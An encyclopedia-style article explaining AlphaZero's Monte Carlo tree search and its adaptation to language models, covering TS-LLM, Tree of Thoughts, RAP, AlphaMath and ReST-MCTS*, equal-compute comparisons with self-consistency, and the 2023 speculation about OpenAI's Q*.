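# AlphaZero-style tree search for language model decoding and training

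## AlphaZero's search and the first tree searches over text, up to mid-2023

AlphaZero-style tree search is a family of methods for getting better answers from a large language model. A language model normally writes its answer from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and keeps whatever it has written. A tree search tries several continuations from the same point, estimates how promising each one is, and spends more computation on the better ones. The methods are named after AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search and training the network on the search's results. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applied both the search and the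 training to text in a framework called TS-LLM.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

To apply tree search to text generation, Feng and colleagues describe it as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and rewards. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token or sentence. Adding the action to the text gives the new state. This step involves no chance, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. The reward is a number that measures how good the result is. Reliable scores for partial answers are rarely available, so the reward is usually zero until the last step, as in Go.

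In tree search over text, the language model is the policy, which proposes the next move. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The size of an action affects how deep the tree gets and whether every option can be listed. If each action is a sentence, the tree stays shallow, but there are too many possible sentences to list, so the search has to sample a handful from the policy. Using tokens as actions makes it possible to list every option, but even a short paragraph becomes a tree a hundred or more levels deep.

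Text also has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who has won. A new mathematics problem comes without an answer key, so researchers train models to score answers. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a finished answer, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step. A value model estimates from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be. The literature does not always distinguish process reward models from value models, but their scores can differ. A step that is correct but does not help solve the problem should get a high score for correctness and a low value.

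The word "reward" also has two uses. Wei and colleagues distinguish between rewards that guide the search on a single problem, without changing the model, and rewards that update the model's parameters in training. AlphaZero uses rewards in both ways, which is a large part of its appeal.

Two simpler techniques are the baselines for the methods that follow. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer. Self-consistency means sampling several complete answers, each with its own chain of thought, and taking the most common one; some variants weight the votes using a reward model. Voting works when different samples can produce the same answer, such as a number, but is of little use for a poem. Neither technique intervenes while a chain is being written, so a bad first step spoils the whole attempt.

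### One simulation, step by step

Go is far too large for a program to examine every line of play. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) estimates that a game has around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaZero therefore searches selectively. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number that estimates the outcome of the game, so it is both a policy model and a value model. Both outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly picks a promising branch, extends it, scores the result and updates the scores of all the steps leading to it. Each such round is called a simulation. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) ran 800 simulations for every move during training.

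For each move in the tree the program stores a prior (the probability that the network gave the move), a count of visits, and the mean of all the values found below it. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it selects the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the mean value and U is a bonus for moves that deserve a closer look:

U = c · prior · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

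"Total visits" counts the visits to all the actions available at that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give this rule in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program from October 2017 whose search AlphaZero reused almost unchanged. Early on, the bonus favours moves with a high prior and few visits. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the mean value. The rule is still standard teaching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero.

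The walk ends at a leaf, a position the search has not yet expanded. There the program calls the network once. The move probabilities become the priors of the new branches, each with zero visits and a mean value of zero, and the value output becomes the leaf's score. Earlier Go programs got this score by playing fast random games to the end, while AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rely on the network alone. Finally, the program backs the score up by going back along the path, adding one visit to every move on it and updating each mean with the new score.

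For example, suppose c = 1 and a language model has written part of a solution and could continue with step A, B or C. The search has made four visits so far, and the square root of four is two.

| Step | Prior | Visits | Mean value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 2 / 2 = 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 2 / 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

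B has the highest score, so the simulation follows B. If it reaches a leaf with a value of 0.9, B's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average of its two results, and the visit counts become 3, 2 and 0.

If the search stopped here, A would still be more likely to be chosen, even though B looks much better, because AlphaZero picks its actual move according to visit counts. A high mean can come from one or two lucky scores, but a move gets a high count only by being selected repeatedly as more scores come in. B would also win the next selection, by about 0.92 to 0.54, and if its leaves kept scoring around 0.7, it would overtake A in visits two simulations later. With hundreds of possible moves and a tree many levels deep, the search needs hundreds of simulations before the counts are reliable.

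Averaging values has another advantage that matters for text. At each position, conventional chess programs pass up the tree the best value for the side to move, and with it the largest errors of their evaluation function. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets a neural network's errors partly cancel out. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a world-champion program, and lost none of their 100 games.

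### The training loop

What the search finds also becomes training data. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays against itself. In every position it runs a search, turns the visit counts into a probability for each move, and plays a move drawn from those probabilities. When the game ends, the rules give an outcome z of −1, 0 or +1. Each position s has now produced a record (s, π, z), where π stands for the search's move probabilities. Training adjusts the network's own move probabilities p and value v so as to reduce a loss:

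l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the real outcome. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the parameters θ small to prevent overfitting, and its c is unrelated to the c in the selection rule. The updated network guides the search in the next games, which supply better data, and the cycle repeats. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 44 million games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips, with 40 milliseconds of search per move.

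The training loop improves the network because the search plays better than the network that guides it. DeepMind measured this difference for AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The raw network, always playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, while the same network with search rated 5,185. The network therefore learns by imitating a much stronger player. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each round as a small gain that makes the next round's games a little better.

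AlphaZero's search improves on its policy by concentrating visits on the moves with the highest values. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this helps only if those values are accurate enough. Accurate values are also harder to learn than the policy, because a whole game yields only one outcome but a set of search probabilities for every position. Board games can make up for this because millions of games can be played with little compute per game, and the rules determine each result exactly. Text has neither advantage, so any attempt to apply AlphaZero to language has to get its values from another source.

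### Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning

In May 2023, two groups skipped training and got values the quickest way available, by prompting a language model for them.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) searches over "thoughts", pieces of text small enough for a model to write several good variants and large enough for it to judge. The model proposes candidate next thoughts under one prompt and, under another, rates the resulting partial solutions or votes for the best of them. The search is either breadth-first, keeping a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each level, or depth-first, following the best one until the model rates it hopeless and then backtracking. Neither algorithm counts visits or passes values back up the tree, and Yao and colleagues left MCTS for future work.

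Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each thought was one line of arithmetic, so the tree had three levels. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times, and the search kept the best five. The search solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4 percent for a single chain of thought and 9 percent for self-consistency over 100 samples. About 60 percent of the chains of thought had already failed after their first line, a kind of mistake that a tree search can recover from.

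Tree of Thoughts achieved that result with about 5,500 generated tokens per game, against 6,700 for 100 chains of thought, although it cost more ($0.74 against $0.47). The chains solved only 49 percent of games, even though Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any one of the 100 was right. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, and the gain was smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On 100 of its questions, a simple version of Tree of Thoughts got 90 right and a chain of thought got 86.

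*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) came closer to AlphaZero with Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses MCTS. One language model both proposes the next action and predicts the state it leads to. In a block-stacking puzzle, an action might be "pick up the orange block", and the state describes where all the blocks are. RAP uses an older selection rule than AlphaZero's, in which the bonus added to the mean value depends only on visit counts, with no prior from the policy. It also has no value model, so each simulation must continue to the end of a solution before it can back anything up.

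Hao and colleagues take the scores from several sources, depending on the task: the probability the model gives to an action, the share of sampled answers that agree, and the probability of "Yes" when they ask the model whether a step is correct. For the blocks, they also compare the predicted arrangement with the goal.

With LLaMA-33B, an open model far weaker than GPT-4, RAP solved 42 percent of the block puzzles that need six moves, using 20 simulations per puzzle. With a chain of thought, the same model solved none of them and GPT-4 solved 40 percent. Part of RAP's gain came from the set-up, because the program listed the legal moves and the comparison with the goal rewarded visible progress. GSM8K offered no such help, and the margin there was smaller. RAP got 48.6 percent right with ten simulations, or 51.6 percent when it pooled the answers from all of them, while self-consistency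 got 46.8 percent with ten samples. Comparing ten simulations with ten samples also favors RAP, because a simulation takes more computation than a sample. The model must write several candidate steps at each point and rate them.

Feng and colleagues saw two limits in this work. One was that values obtained by prompting are unreliable and depend on careful prompts and very capable models. The crossword experiment in Tree of Thoughts supports this. GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct but rare word impossible, which led the search to discard a good branch. With this pruning, the search solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without it, the search found the right solution to 4 puzzles, including 3 that the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps, but it usually failed to choose that solution as its final answer. The Game of 24 gives the complaint less support, because success there depended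 more on which model proposed steps than on which model rated them. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the success rate from 74 to 64 percent when GPT-3.5 only rated steps, and to 31 percent when it only proposed them.

The searches were also limited in depth. Feng and colleagues put the deepest trees at 10 steps for Tree of Thoughts and 7 for RAP, far shallower than AlphaZero's searches in chess or Go. The RAP figure leaves out tests in the paper's October 2023 revision, which used the larger Llama-2 70B on plans of up to 12 moves. On the 12-move plans, RAP succeeded 32 percent of the time when the examples in the prompt were the same length as the plan it had to find, and 9 percent when their lengths varied.

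## The TS-LLM paper: how it works and what it found

Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning left out AlphaZero's trained value model and training loop. Feng and colleagues restored both in TS-LLM, released in September 2023. The final version, published in July 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference, lists Ziyu Wan as first author, so later papers cite the work as Wan et al.

The TS-LLM paper tests the method on five tasks: GSM8K, the Game of 24, PrOntoQA, an alignment task and chess endgames. In PrOntoQA, a logic test, the model reads a list of facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true. In the alignment task, it replies to users' requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the replies. In the chess endgames, it plays against a version of Stockfish weakened to an Elo rating of 1,200, and an illegal move loses the game.

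| Task | Policy | Each node adds | Maximum width | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B | a sentence | 6 | 8 |
| Game of 24 | LLaMA2-7B | a line of arithmetic | 20 | 4 |
| PrOntoQA | LLaMA2-7B | a sentence | 6 | 15 |
| Alignment | GPT-2-small | a token | 50 | 64 |
| Chess endgames | GPT-2-small | a move | 5 | 50 |

LLaMA2-7B is an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned it on each task's training problems. GPT-2-small has only 125 million parameters, tiny even for 2023.

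### Nodes, width and depth

In tasks with natural steps, each node of the tree adds one sentence or move. To expand a node, the program samples continuations from the policy up to the maximum width and drops the duplicates. The node's options then stay fixed, so if none of the six sampled sentences is a good next step, searching below that node can't make up for it. Alignment replies have no natural steps, so each node adds a single token.

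The 64-level trees mentioned in the paper's abstract are far deeper than those of Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning, but each level is a single token from the 125-million-parameter model, so 64 levels hold roughly fifty words. In the earlier work, each level was a whole reasoning step. On the tasks that involve written reasoning, TS-LLM's trees had at most 15 levels, and most searches finished before reaching that limit.

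### Training the value model

The value model learns from solutions written by the policy. For GSM8K and the Game of 24, Feng and colleagues took three versions of the policy, saved at different points of its fine-tuning, and had each write 100 solutions to every training problem. They kept up to 51 different solutions per problem, checked them against the answer key, and labelled correct ones 1 and incorrect ones −1. Every partial solution, from the first line onwards, got the same label as the full solution it came from.

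Training then reduces the squared error between the model's estimates and these labels:

L(φ) = E[ Σₜ (v(sₜ) − zₜ)² ]

Here sₜ is the text after step t, v(sₜ) is the estimated value, zₜ is the label, and φ is the value model's parameters. The estimate that minimizes squared error is the average label. If the policy reaches a correct answer from a given half-finished solution 70 percent of the time, the best estimate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The model therefore learns how likely the policy is to succeed from each point without anyone having to grade individual steps.

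The ORM uses the same loss on finished answers. In practice, one network produces both the values and the ORM's scores. It is a copy of the language model with a small extra part that outputs a number. The number at the end of a step is the value, and the number at the end of the answer is the ORM's score. The exception is chess, where Feng and colleagues used a value model that other researchers had already trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), so the chess results test their search but not their way of learning values.

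The TS-LLM paper compared a trained value model with prompted ones, keeping the policy and the search the same. On the Game of 24, the fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B policy solved 64.8 percent of the puzzles with the trained value model, 21.0 percent with a prompted GPT-3.5 as the value model, and 9.2 percent with a prompted LLaMA2-7B. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 52.5, 45.8 and 37.4 percent.

These differences are large, but the trained model had seen thousands of solutions to the same kind of problem by the same policy, while GPT-3.5 had only a few examples in its prompt. When GPT-3.5 also proposed the steps, the trained model's lead shrank to 3.6 points on the Game of 24 and 1.3 on GSM8K. Still, prompted judges have a serious weakness in detecting wrong answers. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to check finished GSM8K answers. It accepted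 99 percent of the correct ones but rejected only 16 percent of the wrong ones.

### The search variants

Feng and colleagues compared five searches. Two are the breadth-first and depth-first searches from Tree of Thoughts, with the trained value model scoring the candidates. A third, the older form of MCTS used in Reasoning via Planning, backs up a score only after it finishes an answer. When only one answer is needed, these three searches all reduce to greedy value search, which samples some continuations, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats.

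MCTS-α is the search method closest to AlphaZero. It runs a few simulations from the current text, chooses the step with the most visits, and searches again from there, without ever backtracking.

MCTS-Rollout runs the same kind of simulation but always starts from the question, so it can abandon a bad first line even late in the search. It can use any extra compute it is given, and it stops when it has enough complete answers or reaches a compute limit, set at 51,200 tokens per problem on GSM8K and the Game of 24.

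MCTS-α ran only 5 simulations per step on the reasoning tasks and 10 on the other two, compared with AlphaZero's 800 per move. Five simulations are too few to visit each of six candidate steps, so the result depends heavily on the value model's initial estimates. For chess, Feng and colleagues also set the exploration constant c to zero, which removes the bonus U from the selection rule and makes the search follow the highest mean value.

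### The training cycle

A round of training begins with MCTS-α searching for solutions to the training problems, which the program checks against the known answers. The policy then learns to imitate the correct solutions, by minimizing

L(θ) = E[ −log π(y | x) ]

where x is the question, y a correct solution, and θ the policy's parameters. Finally the value model and the ORM train on all the solutions, including the failures. The new models can then run the next search.

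AlphaZero's network learns from the search's visit counts, but TS-LLM's policy is trained only on the text of solutions that worked, so it does not learn how the search ranked the alternatives. This makes the method similar to rejection sampling, which *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied to math word problems. In rejection sampling, the model generates many solutions and is then fine-tuned on the distinct ones that reach the right answer. TS-LLM replaces the plain sampling with a search, so its training is worthwhile only if the search finds better solutions than sampling does.

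### The case for equal-compute comparison

MCTS-α raised accuracy on GSM8K from 41.4 to 51.9 percent, but it generated an average of 561 tokens per problem, compared with 98 for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Feng and colleagues criticize Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning for tending to compare methods by the number of finished answers, which leaves out the steps that a search discards. They instead compare methods at equal compute, letting each one generate about the same number of tokens or run the model about as often. The same model can write five ordinary solutions and vote on them with the tokens that MCTS-α uses on one GSM8K problem.

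Wang and colleagues later made a broader comparison, giving self-consistency the same amount of compute as more elaborate strategies, such as having several copies of a model debate the answer. Self-consistency usually did as well or better, and much of the published improvement from the other strategies had come from extra compute. On the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts beat self-consistency with GPT-4 but did considerably worse with GPT-3.5.

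Self-consistency becomes a stronger baseline when a reward model weights the votes. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that voting accuracy approaches a limit as the number of samples grows, and that weighting raises this limit if the reward model scores correct solutions higher on average. More samples eventually stop helping because a wrong answer with the most weighted votes will keep winning. This limit is one reason to search for better candidates instead of sampling more.

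The table below shows accuracy in percent, or win rate for chess, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The last column uses TS-LLM's ORM to weight the votes. Chess has no final answer to vote on, so that row shows the best result among the sampled candidates.

| Task | Greedy decoding | Greedy value search | MCTS-α | ORM-weighted self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4 (98) | 52.5 (485) | 51.9 (561) | 52.3 (500) |
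| Game of 24 | 12.7 (76) | 64.8 (369) | 63.3 (412) | 50.6 (684) |
| PrOntoQA | 48.8 (92) | 94.4 (126) | 99.4 (190) | 83.2 (273) |
| Chess endgames | 58.1 (37) | 67.8 (402) | 96.9 (797) | 73.8 (782) |

MCTS-α beats weighted self-consistency by 13 points on the Game of 24, 16 on PrOntoQA and 23 on chess, but has no lead on GSM8K. Self-consistency solved 14.6 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles with a plain majority vote and 50.6 percent when the ORM weighted the votes, so part of MCTS-α's gain over the plain vote comes from the trained scorer rather than from search.

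Greedy value search, which doesn't look ahead, did as well as MCTS-α on the two tasks with the shallowest trees. Looking ahead helped on PrOntoQA and helped much more on chess. On the alignment task, greedy value search had an average reward of −1.30, worse than no search, while MCTS-α reached 2.22. The best of several sampled replies scored 1.52, although sampling ran the model three times as often as MCTS-α.

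The chess baseline was weak. The model won an average of 9.8 percent of games with random sampling, compared with 58.1 percent with greedy decoding. This is probably because random sampling produces more illegal moves, each of which loses the game.

### Why the advantage disappears on GSM8K

Feng and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result mainly to the tree's narrowness. Independent samples can start and continue in any way, but a search can only choose among the six or fewer sentences stored at each node. They tested this explanation by sampling whole solutions from inside the tree and taking a weighted vote. Fifty such solutions reached 57.2 percent accuracy, compared with 61.0 percent for fifty unrestricted ones. Voting also adds less when the solutions come from several searches, because the value model has already filtered out those the ORM would have scored low.

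Many of the candidates at a node may also be the same step in different words. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, a paper from October 2026, measured the similarity of continuations from the same point and found that most pairs scored above 0.95, where 1 means identical in direction. Removing exact duplicates leaves these near-duplicates in place, so the search uses tokens on choices that hardly differ.

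A wider tree helps when correct steps are rare. On the Game of 24, raising the maximum width from 6 to 50 increased MCTS-Rollout's accuracy from 43.8 to 80.7 percent, because a wider tree is more likely to contain a correct first line. It also used about twice as many tokens. On GSM8K, raising the width from 6 to 10 made no difference to MCTS-α. It lowered MCTS-Rollout's accuracy from 47.8 to 45.9 percent, because the search more often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a later MCTS method. With 3,000 tokens per problem, that method produced no answer to as many as 74 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions.

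With larger budgets, sampling also caught up on two of the tasks where search had been ahead, so search saved tokens there but did not reach a higher final accuracy. On the Game of 24, 100 samples with weighted votes solved 84.3 percent of the puzzles using 7,900 tokens per puzzle, and 20 runs of MCTS-α solved the same share using 8,300. On PrOntoQA, 20 samples reached 99.8 percent but used about ten times as many tokens as one MCTS-α search. On the alignment task, however, the best of ten MCTS-α replies scored 3.05, while the best of 50 samples scored 2.41 with almost twice as many runs of the model.

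*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GSM8K and Game of 24 experiments with much larger searches. On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search got 56.7 percent right with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem, but only 53.6 percent with 16,000 to 18,000. It concentrated on a few steps and neglected the rest. Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced the selection rule at the root with one that divides the simulations evenly among the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats. Accuracy at the largest budget rose to 58.4 percent. That is still below the 62.7 percent Feng and colleagues got from 100 weighted samples and 10,000 tokens, but the comparison is rough because each group trained its own models.

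Newer models show a similar pattern. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave three open models between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens for each of the hardest MATH-500 problems. With all three models, plain MCTS did slightly worse on average than repeated sampling, while a version that explores less as the tokens run out did 0.7 to 3.3 points better than sampling.

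### One round of training

For the training experiment on GSM8K, Feng and colleagues ran MCTS-α on the 7,500 training problems and collected 78,700 different solutions, of which 73 percent were correct. They then fine-tuned the original LLaMA2-7B on the correct ones and the solutions already in the training set.

With greedy decoding, the new policy got 47.9 percent of the test problems right, up from 41.4 percent. The better of two rejection-sampling baselines got 47.5 percent. On a test of about 1,300 problems, that 0.4-point gap is roughly five problems, too few to show that the search supplied better training data than plain sampling.

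Accuracy with search rose from 51.9 to 56.5 percent. Replacing only the value model and ORM gave 53.2 percent, and replacing only the policy gave 54.1 percent, so both replacements contributed. But ten weighted samples from the old policy had already reached 57.5 percent, using about 1,000 tokens per problem and no further training.

On the alignment task, one round raised the policy's average reward from 0.39 to 1.87, compared with 1.16 for rejection sampling and 2.53 for PPO. Feng and colleagues note that the comparison with PPO is not fully equal because PPO updates the policy many times, although they kept the number of generated tokens about the same. Using search with the retrained models raised TS-LLM's reward to 2.67, slightly above PPO's, but requires a search for every reply.

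### Running time and limits

Token counts still understate the computation a search uses, because they leave out the value model. On eight GPUs, the GSM8K test set took 217 seconds with greedy decoding, 479 seconds with ten weighted samples per problem, and 527 seconds with MCTS-α, even though MCTS-α generated only about half as many tokens as the ten samples. MCTS-Rollout took 2,946 seconds. Miyamoto and colleagues also leave the reward model's computation out of their budgets and say future work should include it.

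*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) reports less favorable results for tree search with language models as judges. On database queries and mathematics problems, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the two alternatives, one of which re-ranks finished answers, and was hardly more accurate. The more advanced methods clearly beat re-ranking only when the judge was at least 90 percent accurate.

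Feng and colleagues describe their program as a prototype, and some of its computation was avoidable. A language model can store its calculations for text it has already read, but their value model was a separate network that processed the whole text again for every new step. When they built the policy and the value model on one shared network, the time to score a node's candidate sentences fell from 1.03 to 0.12 seconds. The shared model broke the rules of the Game of 24 more often, though its accuracy with search stayed about the same. Even so, Feng and colleagues write that TS-LLM cannot yet scale to very large problems.

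TS-LLM also found that combining many searches improved accuracy only slightly. On the Game of 24, MCTS-Rollout's accuracy rose from 71.3 percent with one answer to 73.5 percent with fifty, because all fifty came from the same tree. Building a new tree for each answer gives more variety, but each tree adds more computation.

TS-LLM differs most from AlphaZero in its training, because Feng and colleagues report only one round of the loop. They expected more rounds to make the method more competitive but left them to future work. The Chinese company DeepSeek later tried to train a model over repeated rounds.

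## Later search methods and the guesses about Q* and o1, late 2023 to 2024

Feng and colleagues trained a value model specifically for their search, but PPO already produces one, which developers usually discard after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in September, the same month as TS-LLM, used PPO's value model to guide an MCTS over tokens. When asked to continue a negative text positively, the search succeeded 34 percentage points more often than sampling from the same policy. Picking the best of 50 samples brought little or no gain.

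Two groups went further in 2024 and ran the training loop for more than one round.

### AlphaMath

In *Alpha Math Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues built the value model into the policy. Their method, AlphaMath, adds one small layer to the language model that gives a value between −1 and 1 for the text so far. The usual output layer still gives a probability for every possible next token. Feng and colleagues had tried a shared network to save time, and AlphaMath uses one as its standard design. The search can score an unfinished solution without a rollout, in which the model completes the solution to see how it turns out.

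The training data was 15,000 questions, with final answers but no worked solutions, from GSM8K and MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 was drawn. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek, wrote solutions that mixed text with Python code, and an interpreter ran the code. In each round, Chen and colleagues built ten search trees per question. A branch that reached an answer backed up +1 if the answer matched the key and −1 if it didn't, while an unfinished branch backed up the value layer's estimate. In the first round those estimates were close to zero, so nearly all the information came from finished answers.

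From the trees they sampled up to four correct and four incorrect solutions per question and trained the model to reduce

l = −log π(x⁺ | q) + β · Σ (V(s) − Q(s))²

Here q is the question and x⁺ is a correct solution. V(s) is the model's value for the partial solution s, Q(s) is its mean value from the search, and β weights the second term. The sum covers the steps of both correct and incorrect solutions. TS-LLM gave every partial solution the label of the full solution it came from. AlphaMath uses averages, so a sound first step in a failed solution can keep a high value if other branches from that step succeeded.

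Chen and colleagues stopped after three rounds, when the gains had become small. With greedy decoding, accuracy on MATH had risen from 33.2 percent, for the original model with two examples in its prompt, to 53.6 percent. They compare this mainly with models trained on solutions written by people or GPT-4. The comparison is good evidence that such solutions aren't needed, but it doesn't show whether plain sampling would have produced equally good training data, as it nearly did for Feng and colleagues on GSM8K.

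The evidence on decoding is more direct. Chen and colleagues timed several ways of using the trained model on MATH:

| Decoding method | Accuracy (percent) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| Majority vote over 5 solutions | 61.8 | 2.9 |
| Beam search, keeping 1 partial solution | 62.8 | 3.1 |
| Beam search, keeping 3 partial solutions | 66.3 | 2.3 |
| MCTS with 40 simulations | 64.0 | 10.1 |

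The beam search samples five next steps for each partial solution, keeps the results with the highest values, and repeats. If it keeps only one, it is the same as TS-LLM's greedy value search. This version is the closest match to the majority vote, since both sample five continuations at a time and take about three seconds, and it scores one point higher. Full MCTS scores about two points higher than the majority vote but takes more than three times as long.

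Beam search that keeps three partial solutions looks much better, scoring 66.3 percent in less time than the vote. But it generates 15 candidate steps at a time, and because a GPU can write them in parallel, the running time doesn't reflect much of the extra computation. A vote over 15 solutions would be a fairer comparison, but the timing comparison stops at five solutions. Chen and colleagues call a direct comparison difficult because the vote completes all its candidates, while the beam search drops most of them along the way.

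### ReST-MCTS*

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so training on every solution with a correct answer will teach it those mistakes. In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) tried to filter out such mistakes by using the search tree to score each step.

Once a search ends, the program removes the unfinished branches and checks the remaining answers. It counts a step as correct if at least one path from it leads to a correct answer. It also counts how many more steps the shortest such path needs. The value v of a partial solution after step k then follows from the value before it:

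vₖ = max(vₖ₋₁ + wₖ, 0), where wₖ = (1 − vₖ₋₁)(1 − 2rₖ) / (mₖ + 1)

Here m is the number of remaining steps, and r is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one, so (1 − 2r) is +1 or −1, respectively. Every solution starts at v = 0.

If a problem's shortest solution has three steps, two remain after a correct first step, so w = 1/3 and the value is 1/3. The second and third correct steps each add another third, bringing the value to 1 at the answer. If the second step is wrong, two steps still remain, so w = −(2/3)/3 = −2/9 and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The score therefore reflects both whether a step is correct and how much progress it makes, which other work tends to measure separately with process reward models and value models.

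The value model needs initial training before the first search. To make the data for science questions, Zhang and colleagues cut worked solutions into partial ones, had a weak language model write next steps, and labelled all of those steps wrong. Each round of training then fine-tunes the policy on the correct solutions in the search trees and the value model on scores calculated from the trees. They ran two rounds.

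In the main result, the search reached 48.5 percent on MATH, compared with 42.5 percent for self-consistency using the same number of tokens. This is one of the better equal-compute results for tree search from this period. The second round of training mattered, because after one round the search had not fully overtaken self-consistency.

The evidence that tree search improves the policy itself is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, ReST-MCTS*, with ReST-EM, a repeated form of rejection sampling. After two rounds of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.3 percent on MATH with ReST-MCTS* and 33.5 percent with ReST-EM. Before these rounds, the model had scored 20.8 percent, or 30.0 percent with a few examples in its prompt.

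The other two models got worse at MATH. A version of Mistral-7B rose from 29.3 to 31.1 percent in the first round, then fell to 24.4 percent in the second, and SciGLM-6B fell from 25.2 to 23.9 percent over the two rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as continuous. That is true of the average over MATH and two other benchmarks but not of MATH alone, even though most of the training questions were mathematical.

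### How accurate the judge has to be

Both methods depend on a model that can tell good partial solutions from bad ones. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* found 90 percent accuracy necessary in tests with an artificial judge. The judge was given the right answer, but it reported the true score only with a set probability and otherwise reported the opposite. When that probability was 80 percent or lower, tree search did worse than re-ranking a few finished answers.

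Few real judges came close to 90 percent. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76 percent of the time on two sets of database questions and 94 percent of the time on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 did so between 64 and 72 percent of the time. Judges did much better when they were also shown the results of running the programs, which raised GPT-3.5 from 67 to 90 percent on Spider, the easier database set. Even then, tree search answered 66 percent of the Spider questions correctly and re-ranking 67 percent. With a perfect judge, tree search reached 76 percent and re-ranking 71 percent, so search does have an advantage on this task, but only with a very good judge.

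This is because the search keeps extending a wrong partial program if it gets a high score, and hardly explores the alternatives. Re-ranking chooses among complete programs, so one bad score does not stop the others from being written.

The 90 percent threshold is specific to this set-up, in which a 13-billion-parameter model wrote the programs and general language models, some of them fine-tuned, judged them. A value model trained on thousands of trees built with the same policy should do better than a prompted judge, but it can still fail in the same way. On AlphaMath's test problems, the values of steps in incorrect solutions clustered near −1 and near 1, so the model wrongly gave many of these steps close to the maximum value.

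### Q* and the AlphaGo theory

By the time these papers appeared, many people believed OpenAI had already made the combination work. On November 22, 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, the news site The Information reported a technical breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) describes a similar Reuters story, in which two anonymous sources said researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The system could solve grade-school mathematics problems. One source said the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had acknowledged the project and the letter in a memo to staff. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

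The journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* that Reuters had not seen the letter and that later reporting did not connect Altman's dismissal to Q*. Lee had no inside sources, but he made what he called an educated guess that Q* was an attempt to combine a language model with AlphaGo-style search, and ideally to train the result with reinforcement learning.

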